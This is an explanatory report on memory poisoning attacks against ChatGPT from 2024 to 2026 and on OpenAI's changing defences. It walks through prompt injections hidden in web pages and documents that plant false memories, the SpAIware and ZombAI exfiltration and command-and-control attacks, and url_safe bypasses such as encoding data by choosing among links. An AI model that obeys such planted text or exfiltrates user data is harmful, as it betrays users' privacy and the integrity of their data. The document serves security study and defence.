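# How OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory controls after memory poisoning disclosures, 2024 to 2026

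## How ChatGPT's memory works and how it is poisoned

ChatGPT can carry information about a user from one conversation into the next. Someone who mentions being vegetarian in March can get meat-free recipes in June without saying so again. OpenAI calls this function memory and began testing it in February 2024. In a memory poisoning attack, an outsider causes ChatGPT to remember something that serves the outsider and that the user never intended it to remember, such as a false fact or a standing instruction. The attacker does not need access to the account. The attack can work if the user only asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page or document in which the attacker has placed text. Security researchers have published working examples since May 2024. Over the same period, OpenAI has repeatedly changed the memory function and its controls, sometimes for security and sometimes to improve the product.

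### Notes kept outside the model

The language model inside ChatGPT keeps nothing between chats. A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Training fixes its internal numbers, and a chat does not change them. The model works only from its context, the text that the surrounding software assembles for each answer. The context starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions from OpenAI, followed by the messages so far and the contents of any page or file brought into the conversation. A new chat starts with a new context.

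ChatGPT's memory software stores short notes outside the model and places them in the context of later chats, where the model processes them like any other text. A memory write is any event that adds, changes or deletes these notes.

The first version was simple enough for outsiders to work out within a day. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, which described a tool named "bio" (Willison, 2024). A tool is a function outside the model that the model calls by producing text in an agreed format. Text the model sent to bio was stored and later appeared in a part of the context that the prompt called the "model set context". In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger also described that part in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace the Red. It came at the end of the system prompt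 and listed the stored memories, each with a date whose meaning he could not work out. In November 2025, *HackedGPT*, from the security company Tenable, described the same arrangement. All three relied on what ChatGPT printed about itself, which is weaker evidence than documentation, but they agree across 21 months.

These separate notes are now known as saved memories. The user could ask ChatGPT to save one ("Please remember that I like cookies" worked for Rehberger), or the model could decide by itself that a detail was worth keeping. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the feature, a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish and later gets a jellyfish in a party hat as an idea for the child's birthday card. Unprompted saving seems to have been patchy. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, saved memories depended on strong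 cues, such as the word "remember", and the system retained only what it had written down. The model's discretion matters for security because ChatGPT can save a memory without the user asking. Memory was also on by default, as both Embrace the Red and Tenable point out, so even people who had never opened the settings had it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added chat-history reference, which lets ChatGPT use information from past chats that was never saved as a separate memory. The feature draws on a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. Users can turn off chat-history reference and keep their saved memories.

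### Why a web page can pass for the user

Poisoning usually begins with indirect prompt injection, in which the assistant reads a web page, file or email containing hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has followed an instruction in text that the recruiter only wanted it to assess.

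Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send the command and the surname separately, so the database can't run the surname as a command. David C argues that language models offer no way to separate instructions from data, because they only predict the next token from the text so far.

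Developers label each part of the context as coming from the system, the user or an outside tool, and train the model to give these sources different authority. But as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, all of it still goes into one token sequence and through the same layers of the network. The labels are also text, so the model has to learn to act on them.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well a model identifies where text comes from. They built classifiers that read the model's internal activity and estimate which source it takes a passage to come from. They then removed the labels from an ordinary conversation about gardening and relabelled all of it as user text. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning still registered as 85% reasoning and only 2% user, so style outweighed the label. In a separate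 set of 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where confusion about sources was lowest and 70% where it was highest. A sentence on a web page that sounds like a user's request can therefore gain some of the authority of one, whatever its label.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same space, unless something enforces a separation between them. The proof does not rule out defences that work most of the time, or fixed rules in the software around the model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens the attack to phishing and calls resistance to it a "hard, open problem". A month later, the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'",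 as Fortune (2025) reported.

### The four steps of poisoning

Poisoning a memory takes four steps. ChatGPT reads hostile content, writes a memory as a result, recalls that memory in a later chat, and then gives a false answer, leaks private data or takes an unwanted action. The delay distinguishes this from ordinary prompt injection. An ordinary injection must be in the context each time it takes effect, but Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a poisoned memory needs only one successful write.

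Suppose a 34-year-old woman asks ChatGPT to summarise an article about growing tomatoes. The page contains a line she can't see, instructing ChatGPT to record her age as 71.

At the reading step, a scanner could find the line and remove it before the page reaches the model. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden in Memory*, and their best scanner scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the planted text. A filter that only looks for known phrases would do worse because, as David C warns, an attacker can reword an instruction without limit. If the line gets through, the model may still summarise the article and ignore it.

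The second step is the memory write, and a control here would keep the false age out of storage. In May 2024, Embrace the Red proposed that once a chat contains untrusted content, the software should stop running tools automatically, or at least show the user the action and let them decide first. ChatGPT would ask the woman whether to save that she is 71, and she would say no. The software would enforce this rule, so no wording on the page could get the model to bypass it. But the rule would have to cover more than explicit save commands. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) treats any content that can influence what the system decides to store as exposed, and a page can state a false age as fact without telling ChatGPT to save it.

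Dash and colleagues found that AI agents typically store whatever the model decides to store, with no check in between. A simple alternative to adding a check is to tell the model, in its system prompt, not to form memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested that instruction on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, in a simulated assistant. For planted memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, their attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with no defence and 94.6% with the plain instruction. Refining the instruction by automated search cut the rate to 1.2%, but it rose to 15.2% when they let the attack adapt to the refined version.

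Some weeks later the woman asks for an exercise plan, and the note about her age enters the new context. A control at this third step would leave the note out, but it would have to judge the bare statement "the user is 71" without the tomato article. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested a filter at this step on memories of ordinary conversations, with no planted entries. The filter discarded 2.2% of the memories it checked, which affected 14.9% of the questions, and a blind audit found grounds in the content for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. A note labelled with its origin ("from a web page") would be much easier to judge, but Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

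Recall has not been much of an obstacle to an attacker who poisons ChatGPT's saved memories. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing every stored memory in the context, whatever the question. That may no longer be true for all accounts. As of October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT as selecting memories by relevance.

The last step is the harm, which in this case is an exercise plan for a much older woman. ChatGPT could catch the error by mentioning the age and asking whether it is right. Checks at this step are better suited to harmful actions, because software can hold a purchase or an email until the user confirms it. They can also help against exfiltration, the sending of private data to an outside party (for example inside the address of an image), because the software can inspect the address first. A false answer is harder to catch because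 it looks like any other personalised reply.

### How often each step succeeds

The steps can fail independently, and the most direct evidence comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open-source memory systems, none of them ChatGPT's. The researchers added one poisoned item to the material an AI agent read in its first task, then tracked it through the agent's later tasks. Before the attack was tuned, four of the five systems stored the poison in about 98% or 99% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, stored it in 61%. Recall varied far more, from 33% of later tasks in one system to 90% in another. When the agent recalled the poison, it did what the attacker wanted in only about a quarter of cases, or 14% with Mem0. Tuned attacks succeeded more often, up to 64% in one system.

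The subject of the later question also makes a large difference. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a poisoned memory, it influenced 54% of conversations on a related subject and none on an unrelated one. When the model was using tools to carry out tasks, the figures were 79% and 13%. The false age would probably spoil the exercise plan but not affect an answer about spreadsheets, so it could go unnoticed for months.

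Those tests ran in simulated assistants. On the real ChatGPT website, with GPT-5.4, the same researchers got ChatGPT to save the intended memory in 24 of 25 manual attempts. This shows that outside content could still cause a memory write in the live product as of their May 2026 paper. The attempts used attacks chosen from those that had already worked in simulation, so the figure is not the success rate of an average hostile page.

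The steps are separate, so fixing one can leave the others unchanged. If OpenAI blocks a route by which data leaks out, a poisoned memory that used the route stays in storage and can still distort answers. If it stops attackers from saving memories, the ones they saved before the fix remain.

### The controls of February 2024

OpenAI announced memory on 13 February 2024, at first for a small portion of users, and by September it had reached the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans. The announcement came with four main controls:

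- **An off switch.** With memory off, ChatGPT neither created memories nor used them. Owners of Enterprise accounts could turn it off for a whole organisation.
- **A list of memories.** Users could read the stored items in the settings, or ask ChatGPT what it remembered.
- **Deletion.** Users could remove single items or clear everything, and could also tell ChatGPT in conversation to forget something. Deleting a chat did not delete the memories that came from it.
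- **Temporary chats.** These stayed out of the history, did not use memory and did not serve to train OpenAI's models.

OpenAI presented this as a matter of privacy and user choice. It also said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. OpenAI did not mention prompt injection or any other attack in the announcement.

Turning memory off would have kept the false age from being saved, but the woman would have lost the whole feature. A temporary chat would also have worked if she had opened one before asking about tomatoes. The memory list and delete button could help only after the false age was saved, and only if she checked the list. None of these controls treated a memory that came from a web page differently from one that came from her.

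OpenAI soon added a "Memory updated" notice to the chat, citing feedback from the test. The notice linked to the stored memories. By May 2024, Rehberger had used documents, images and web pages to plant memories. He recommended the notice to users as the main sign that something was wrong, though it appeared only after the memory had been stored.

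## The first disclosures in 2024: false memories and SpAIware

Johann Rehberger published his first attacks on ChatGPT's memory in May 2024. OpenAI had recently extended the feature to all subscribers of the paid Plus plan outside Europe and South Korea, as VentureBeat reported. Rehberger showed that text written by a stranger could end up among a user's saved memories. Over the rest of the year he built more harmful attacks on the same weakness, and OpenAI fixed some of the problems he reported.

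### Three routes into memory

Rehberger tried three ways of bringing outside text into a chat: a document from a connected app, an uploaded image and a web page.

Connected apps, which let ChatGPT open files in Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive, were so new that Rehberger had first noticed them the day before. He put a list of false statements into a Google document, with instructions to remember them, and referred to the document in a chat. According to Embrace the Red, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. In a longer demonstration, he hid the instructions inside a larger document. As a result, according to Al-Sibai in *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds*, ChatGPT recorded that he was more than 100 years old and lived in the Matrix.

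An uploaded image worked as well, and was the first demonstration he got running. He only had to ask ChatGPT to analyse the picture.

Browsing was harder to exploit. ChatGPT fetched his test page but did not call the memory tool, although web pages had been an easy route for prompt injection in the past. At first he suspected that the software enforced a rule, such as blocking tools once a chat contains outside content, but more testing ruled that out. The protection seemed to depend on a language model judging the text. He got past it two or three times by combining the memory request with a request for something else. Delaying the memory request until a later turn in the conversation also worked, but unreliably.

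He soon reported better results in a follow-up post on Embrace the Red, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*. Web pages could now add memories, or erase all of them, with a reported success rate close to 100%. He didn't say how many attempts he made, but he put the test pages online so that readers with access to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's current model, could try them.

The victim of such an attack saw the "Memory updated" notice at the top of ChatGPT's response, but the same notice appeared when the user had asked ChatGPT to remember something. One document could add dozens of memories at once, so Rehberger proposed limiting how many ChatGPT could save at a time. He also wanted ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before deleting all memories.

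### Why "model safety" mattered

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than as a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the flaw had nothing to do with model safety and wrote that he would like to understand the reasoning better.

In April 2023, OpenAI launched a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Rewards ranged from $200 to $6,500 per flaw, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. Problems with the content of prompts and responses did not qualify unless they had "an additional directly verifiable security impact". OpenAI wanted researchers to report model safety issues through a separate form, because these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its own researchers would use those reports to improve the model.

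If OpenAI applied the same thinking a year later, the label largely determined the kind of remedy. A security flaw normally leads to a patch, with a version number and a date after which the old attack should fail. A model safety issue is handled through research and training, which may make a later model more resistant to the attack, but no single release tells users that the problem is closed.

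There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. A patch to the app does not make the model any better at telling instructions from data. Rehberger (2024) agrees, writing in *Trust No AI*, his paper on prompt injection in commercial products, that the problem "currently does not have a deterministic fix". A partial model-level defence had also achieved little in the browsing tool, where he needed only minor changes to get round it. The harm he had demonstrated by May was limited, because a false memory stayed inside the user's own account, where the user could find and delete it, and the attacker received no data.

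The flaw lay partly in the model, which could be tricked, and partly in ChatGPT's software, which wrote to memory without asking the user. The missing check was a design decision that ordinary code could change. OpenAI already offered such a check for custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT. Their builders could flag an action in an outside service as consequential, and ChatGPT would then ask the user before taking it. Embrace the Red found it surprising that OpenAI had not added the same check to its own built-in tools, especially once it had introduced memory.

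The result also fits a standard definition of a security problem. Security specialists aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Integrity means that nobody changes the data improperly, so a stranger who adds entries to a user's memory, or erases them all, violates it.

The case against the closure seems stronger. The confirmation step Rehberger proposed would probably have kept most planted memories out of storage, though users would have had to answer an extra question in chats that contain outside content. If OpenAI thought that was too much to ask of users, it could have said so. Rehberger asked vendors to document whether they regard a behaviour like this as an accepted risk or an unintended flaw, because users need to know which risks a vendor has accepted.

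In March 2026, almost two years later, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty programme for safety problems, "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. The programme does not list false memories that have no further consequence, but OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. Rehberger's May report included such a remedy, so it would have stood a better chance under these rules than under those of 2023.

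### A memory that stops ChatGPT from answering

Rehberger said he would keep publishing demonstrations to show that this was a security issue. One of them, Embrace the Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, attacked ChatGPT's availability. He used a document to plant a single memory, worded as a user preference, that made ChatGPT answer every question with a notice that it was under maintenance.

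ChatGPT showed "Memory updated" once, when it saved the entry. After that, the user got the maintenance notice in every chat, including new ones. Security specialists call this a denial of service, and this one was persistent because it lasted until the user found and deleted the entry or turned memory off. Someone who had never opened the memory settings would have had little reason to look there, and might well have believed the notice and waited. Rehberger joked that people would soon be cleaning up their parents' ChatGPT memories over the holidays. He also wondered when someone would build antivirus-style tools to scan AI memories.

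ChatGPT is supposed to follow stored preferences about how it answers. When OpenAI announced memory, one example was a user who likes meeting notes with headlines, bullets and a list of action items at the end. The planted entry was also worded as a preference about answers, so a filter for commands in stored memories could easily have let it through.

### SpAIware

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report, this time of an attack on confidentiality. He later named the attack SpAIware and described it in Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A web page or document planted a memory that made the ChatGPT app for macOS send every later message from the user and ChatGPT to a server Rehberger controlled.

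The messages left the app through image addresses. To display an online image, an app requests it from a server, and whoever runs that server can read the full address requested. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction that makes ChatGPT include an image in its reply and add the user's words to the end of the image's address. The app sends those words to the server when it tries to load the image. The image can be invisible, so the user may not notice.

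This leak was more than a year old, first reported in April 2023 according to Rehberger's timeline. In December 2023 OpenAI introduced url_safe, a check on whether ChatGPT may show an image or link from a given address. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the check as an imperfect step in the right direction. It ran in the app, not on OpenAI's servers, and at first only the web version had it. The iOS app remained open to the leak, and the macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same gap.

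Before ChatGPT had memory, hostile text could leak data only from a chat that contained it, and the user ended the leak by starting a new chat. With memory, one successful injection affected every later chat. If the page about tomatoes in the earlier example had carried a SpAIware instruction, the woman's request for an exercise plan some weeks later would have gone to the attacker, along with ChatGPT's reply and anything she asked about her job or health. Deleting the chat about tomatoes would not have stopped the leak.

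Memory was also a more reliable place for an attacker to plant instructions than places such as emails or shared files. A poisoned email or file takes effect only when the assistant retrieves it, usually because the user has asked about something related, whereas ChatGPT's memories entered every conversation whatever the subject. For this reason, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which compares attacks on AI applications with conventional malware, describes SpAIware as a "durable implant". The paper overstates the case when it says that this kind of storage guarantees reactivation, since a model can have a planted instruction in its context and still not follow it. In Rehberger's demonstration, though, ChatGPT did follow the planted instruction.

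His original injection stopped working some time in July, while OpenAI had the report. He did not say what had changed. As with browsing in May, a different wording was enough to get past the obstacle, and he used the new injection in the video he published.

### What version 1.2024.247 fixed

In September 2024, about three months after the report, OpenAI released the fix in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app. Rehberger presented the attack on 20 September at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference.

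The update closed the leak through images. According to his later account, the macOS and iOS apps had not used the url_safe check until then. After the update, the apps would no longer load an image from an address that had not passed the check, so a planted SpAIware instruction could not send chat text to an attacker's server this way. The instruction itself stayed in memory until the user deleted it.

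The update also did not stop prompt injections from writing new memories. Rehberger wrote in his post that a website or untrusted document "can still invoke the memory tool to store arbitrary memories". An attacker could still plant a false age, erase all stored memories or make ChatGPT refuse to answer, since none of these requires sending data to an outside server. Rehberger also warned that url_safe still let some information through.

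Press reports differed on how much OpenAI had fixed. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) called SpAIware a "now-patched" vulnerability, but later explained that the patch closed the exfiltration route. TechSpot more accurately called the patch a partial fix. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI whether more patches would follow and had received no reply when the article appeared.

The two reports show fairly clearly how the labels affected OpenAI's response. In May, Rehberger showed that outsiders could write to a user's memory, and OpenAI closed the ticket. When he showed the same memory write together with a data leak in June, OpenAI fixed the leak but left the memory write available for later attacks. Both responses are consistent with the 2023 bounty rules, under which a problem with prompts and responses counted only if it had a verifiable security impact.

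### ZombAI: a memory that fetches new orders

An attacker using SpAIware could not change the planted instructions after ChatGPT saved them to memory. Rehberger removed that limitation in a demonstration he called ZombAI, which he reported to OpenAI in early October 2024 and presented in December at Black Hat Europe, another security conference.

The attack again began by planting a memory, this time from a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The memory contained only an instruction to visit another GitHub page and carry out what was written there, so the attacker could keep directing ChatGPT by posting new instructions. Rehberger had planned for ChatGPT to check once a day, but for the demonstration he had it check at the start of each conversation. ChatGPT also used its memory to keep track of which instruction to fetch next.

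Attackers often control infected computers from a central server, an arrangement called command and control. A group of computers controlled this way is a botnet. Embrace the Red's *AI Domination* describes ZombAI as the foundation for a new kind of botnet made up of ChatGPT accounts. The commands in the demonstration were playful. The first changed the user's name in memory, and another had ChatGPT generate a picture of the user from false memories that earlier commands had planted, including the name Neo and an age of 102.

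To get data out, Rehberger had to get past url_safe, which by then also protected the macOS and iOS apps. He found addresses that passed the check and belonged to services where any customer can read a log of incoming requests. An attacker who rented space there could collect whatever ChatGPT sent. A month after OpenAI closed the leak behind SpAIware, he could again extract private data from ChatGPT.

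"Remote control" here means influence over ChatGPT, not over the victim's computer. In the demonstration, ChatGPT fetched the attacker's orders only when the user was chatting with it, and it could do only what its own tools allowed. Rehberger showed control of a single ChatGPT account, and the botnet was a projection from that. The attack was still a large step beyond SpAIware, because the attacker no longer had to decide in advance what to steal or falsify.

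Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and counted ZombAI as the first case of command and control achieved purely through prompts. They argued that this kind of command and control depends on persistence, because an attacker cannot keep directing an assistant that doesn't retain instructions between chats. None of the three cases they listed from 2023 had persistence, but five of the twelve from 2024 did, including SpAIware and ZombAI.

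On 10 December 2024, Tenable reported a url_safe bypass to OpenAI, and learned of Rehberger's work only afterwards. Tenable later planted memories through web searches. Some of the url_safe bypasses that Rehberger had reported in October 2024 still worked in 2025, when he published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace the Red.

Rehberger's October report repeated his main recommendations from May, including the confirmation step. In December 2024, he wrote in *Trust No AI* that OpenAI had decided not to require human confirmation for saving memories. He still listed the planted maintenance notice among the attacks this made possible.

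## The url_safe check on images and links

OpenAI introduced the url_safe check in December 2023, before ChatGPT had memory, to stop conversations from leaking through images. In September 2024 the check closed the leak behind SpAIware, but Rehberger found ways past it within weeks. OpenAI has since extended the check and changed its rules, and researchers have kept finding gaps.

### How an address carries data out

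In the address "example.com/photos/cat.png", example.com is the domain, which determines the server the app contacts. In the SpAIware attack, ChatGPT put the user's messages in the part of the address after the domain. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request. If an image address ends in "age-34", the server's owner can read the age in the log even if the server returns no image.

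ChatGPT writes images and links in Markdown, which formats text with ordinary punctuation, and the app displays the images and makes the links clickable. Images are more dangerous than links because the app requests an image as soon as it appears in a reply, whereas a link sends nothing until the user clicks it.

Rehberger could still demonstrate this leak, with a consenting victim, the day before he noticed OpenAI's fix. According to Embrace the Red, after the fix the web app sent each image's address to url_safe, a service on OpenAI's servers, before loading the image. If the service classified the address as unsafe, the app left the image out, so the outside server never received a request. Tenable later found that most links went through the same check, and that unsafe ones disappeared from the output.

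Microsoft had chosen a blunter remedy for the same leak in Bing Chat, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. In May 2023 it added a Content-Security-Policy, a set of rules for what a browser may load on a page, to block most images. Anyone can read such a policy. OpenAI's method let ChatGPT keep showing images from around the web, but only OpenAI knew how the service decided which URLs were safe. Willison called OpenAI's solution "half-baked" and expected attackers to get data past it in subdomains or file names.

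### Why the other apps went without it

The service checked a URL only when an app requested it, and at first only the web app did. The iOS app displayed replies with separate code, which continued to load images unchecked. In December 2023, Rehberger suggested that OpenAI run the check on its servers before a reply reached any app. OpenAI would then need to write the check only once, and new apps would have it from the start.

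He guessed that OpenAI had put the check in the app for speed. ChatGPT sends a reply as the model produces it, so a check on the server might have to delay part of the reply until it had the whole address. The iOS app lacked the check for about nine months, until the SpAIware fix. Embrace the Red gives no date for a fix to the Android app.

### Leaks through unaltered addresses

Even where the check ran, it let some data through. On the day he discovered the check, Rehberger set up 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and url_safe approved nine of them. He couldn't tell why it approved the address for "a" but not the one for "d". He leaked the word "hi" by having ChatGPT load two approved images in turn. The method was slow and easy to notice. He recommended limiting the number of images in a reply.

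The security company Imperva learned more about url_safe by sending it queries. In *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, written soon after OpenAI introduced memory, Imperva concluded that the service mainly ran a text search. An address passed if the same string already appeared in what the user had supplied, including saved custom instructions. Some domains were exceptions. Addresses at google.com passed with any subdomain, and addresses at openai.com passed whatever came after the domain.

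The text search was sensible because ChatGPT can't have added private data to an address that was in the conversation before it replied. But an attacker who could plant text in the conversation could supply one address for each character and have ChatGPT load the ones that spelled out a password. Imperva found that this worked, but also judged that extracting large amounts of data without detection had become much harder.

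In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) used the same principle against a different tool, which opens web pages. ChatGPT would open an address only if it appeared in full in the user's prompt, and it refused to fill in a blank in an address with the user's age. Schwartzman therefore listed six complete addresses, one for each age range from "under 10" to "50 to 60", and had ChatGPT open the one that matched the user's age. His server recorded which address it opened. He hid the instruction in a long piece of code that a victim might paste into ChatGPT after a stranger promised a funny answer.

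The user didn't need to have stated an age, since ChatGPT could infer one from a remark about retiring in five years. For cases where ChatGPT had no such clue, Schwartzman proposed using its memory. A first injection would tell ChatGPT to save any later hint about the user's age, and a second, perhaps a month later, would retrieve the answer for the attacker.

Schwartzman reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's bug bounty, and was told the report was "non applicable". MITRE, which assigns public reference numbers to software flaws, declined to issue one because ChatGPT is a web application that customers don't control. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency told him it could do nothing because of OpenAI's terms of use. He decided to publish, and suggested that ChatGPT either ask for confirmation before opening any link or refuse to open links when the prompt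 contains pasted text.

The demonstration was modest, since the victim had to paste in a stranger's text and the attacker learned only an age range. But OpenAI's rule was meant to keep private data out of web requests, and Schwartzman had used a web request to extract private data, which is hard to reconcile with the label "Non applicable".

### How much a choice can reveal

These attacks encode information in the choice among fixed addresses. Choosing one of n equally likely options conveys log2(n) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice between two links conveys one bit, and a choice among eight conveys three. A choice among Schwartzman's six links conveyed about 2.6 bits. A set of 37 links, enough for the letters, the digits and a space, conveys about 5.2 bits per request.

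An attacker can combine the bits carried by several requests. The table gives the smallest number of requests that could carry each of two kinds of private information, assuming the attacker sees every request in order.

| Links available | Bits per request | Requests for an exact age (100 possibilities) | Requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 | 20 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3 | 8 |
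| 37 | 5.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 | 2 |

These are theoretical minimums. With 37 links, the obvious method is to send the code one digit at a time, which takes six requests. To do it in four, ChatGPT would first have to convert the code into another number system.

A check that examines one address at a time can't prevent this kind of leak, because each address is harmless on its own and identical for every user. Even one approved link can leak one bit if ChatGPT opens it only when, say, the user is over 50. To stop the leak completely, OpenAI would have to prevent the attacker from seeing the requests, or prevent private data from affecting which requests ChatGPT makes.

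### Trusted domains

Spelling out a secret through fixed links is slow. In October 2024 Rehberger reported a much faster method, which used domains that url_safe approved regardless of the text that followed them. If ChatGPT can write freely in the rest of the address, a single request can carry a whole message. A hundred characters drawn from the same 37 symbols carry about 520 bits, a hundred times as much as one choice among 37 links.

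Embrace the Red lists three conditions for a route that sends data to an attacker. The domain must pass url_safe, it must accept data in an ordinary web request, and the attacker must be able to see what it received. GitHub, where ZombAI fetched its instructions, failed the last condition because only its owner, Microsoft, can read the server logs. Microsoft's cloud storage met all three. Its customers get addresses under windows.net and can read their own logs. Rehberger also reported a gap involving apache.org.

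The windows.net route still worked in 2025, when Rehberger used it for a more damaging demonstration. By then ChatGPT had chat-history reference, and its system prompt contained details of the user's recent conversations. Embrace the Red describes how a malicious PDF made ChatGPT copy those details into an image's address. This could expose earlier chats, while SpAIware could send an attacker only what the user and ChatGPT wrote after the memory was planted. The PDF attack needed no planted memory and could also take saved memories.

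Rehberger asked OpenAI about the flaw several times in the month before he published, but received no update. He withheld the text of the injection because the attack still worked. He recommended that OpenAI publish its list of trusted domains and let business customers manage their own. He later said that around August 2025, about ten months after his report, OpenAI added protections that stopped this attack and the ones he had shown at Black Hat Europe.

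Tenable found that url_safe also trusted bing.com. Links in Bing search results go to a bing.com address, which forwards the browser to the actual site. Any site Bing had indexed, including an attacker's, therefore had a bing.com address that url_safe approved. Tenable's advisory TRA-2025-06, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, describes this as "essentially an open redirect as a service".

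Bing's forwarding links don't work if anyone alters them, so Tenable could not add private data to one. Instead, it had Bing index a separate page for each letter and used the links to those pages to leak words one letter, or about 4.7 bits, per request. The same gap helped with phishing. ChatGPT would summarise a blog post and end with a link to a malicious site, which url_safe approved because the link started at Bing.

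OpenAI acknowledged Tenable's report on the day it arrived, 10 December 2024. The advisory records six requests for an update between then and 4 March 2025. The only OpenAI activity it lists in those months is adding another person to the conversation, and the flaw was unresolved when Tenable published. In November 2025 Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the problems it had reported, but did not say whether this was one of them. Its demonstration of a data leak through Bing links also worked on ChatGPT 5, which came out in August 2025, so the gap remained for at least eight months after the report.

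### From trusted sites to public addresses

Sometime in 2025, Rehberger noticed that he could no longer see the web app's calls to url_safe. OpenAI had most likely moved the check to its servers, as he had recommended in 2023, though he could not confirm this. The move would protect every app at once, but it would also make the check harder to study, because researchers could no longer query it from the app as Imperva had done.

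By then ChatGPT was also fetching more web pages directly from OpenAI's servers, where a check in the app doesn't help. Deep research, an agent launched in February 2025, reads many web pages to write a report. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company did not allow it to "navigate to or construct arbitrary URLs", to keep it from putting a secret in an address. Later that year, the security company Radware got deep research to leak data from a Gmail inbox by having it read a single malicious email. Radware's *ShadowLeak* stresses that the data left from OpenAI's servers and that the user saw nothing. The rule either had exceptions or did not work as OpenAI had described.

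OpenAI then allowed ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it had received them. Schwartzman had bypassed much the same rule in 2024, and Radware bypassed this one the same way. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that supplied 37 complete links and had ChatGPT open them one after another to spell out the stolen text. Radware reported the vulnerability on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

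*ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026) reported that, after that fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had put it in the chat. On 28 January 2026, OpenAI published the general version of the rule. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records public web addresses much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can load a page or image automatically only if its exact address is in the crawler's index. Otherwise, the software either directs the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

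OpenAI gave two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. A trusted site can forward a request somewhere else, which is how the Bing gap worked, although OpenAI's post does not mention Bing. A strict list would also produce so many false alarms that users would get used to clicking through them.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) described the mechanism, now written "Safe Url", as a backstop for cases where an attacker persuades the model to comply. OpenAI said that most attempts to steal data fail because the model refuses. The company no longer relied on recognising every malicious text. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 had worked in half of the tests with a particular user request. By March 2026, Safe Url also covered page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in deep research.

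### What the public-index rule leaves open

The rule defends well against data written into an address. An address invented for one user, such as one ending in "age-34", should not be in the index, and neither should a windows.net address with a conversation attached. A link also no longer passes just because it begins with bing.com.

But the choice of which link to open can still leak data. If an attacker has 37 pages in the index, opening one of them conveys about 5.2 bits. Rehberger pointed out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has enough indexed pages already. An attacker with thousands could use each page to represent a whole word. He reported that OpenAI's technical paper on the rule also acknowledges the one-page-per-letter method. OpenAI promised only to stop the agent from quietly leaking data "through the URL itself".

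This rule does much more to prevent a SpAIware-style transcript of everything the user types than to protect a door code or a diagnosis from a short list. Sending a 1,000-character message through 37 indexed pages takes about 1,000 requests, which would be slow and conspicuous, but sending an exact age takes only two. The attacker also has to get the pages indexed beforehand, which leaves public traces that investigators could follow.

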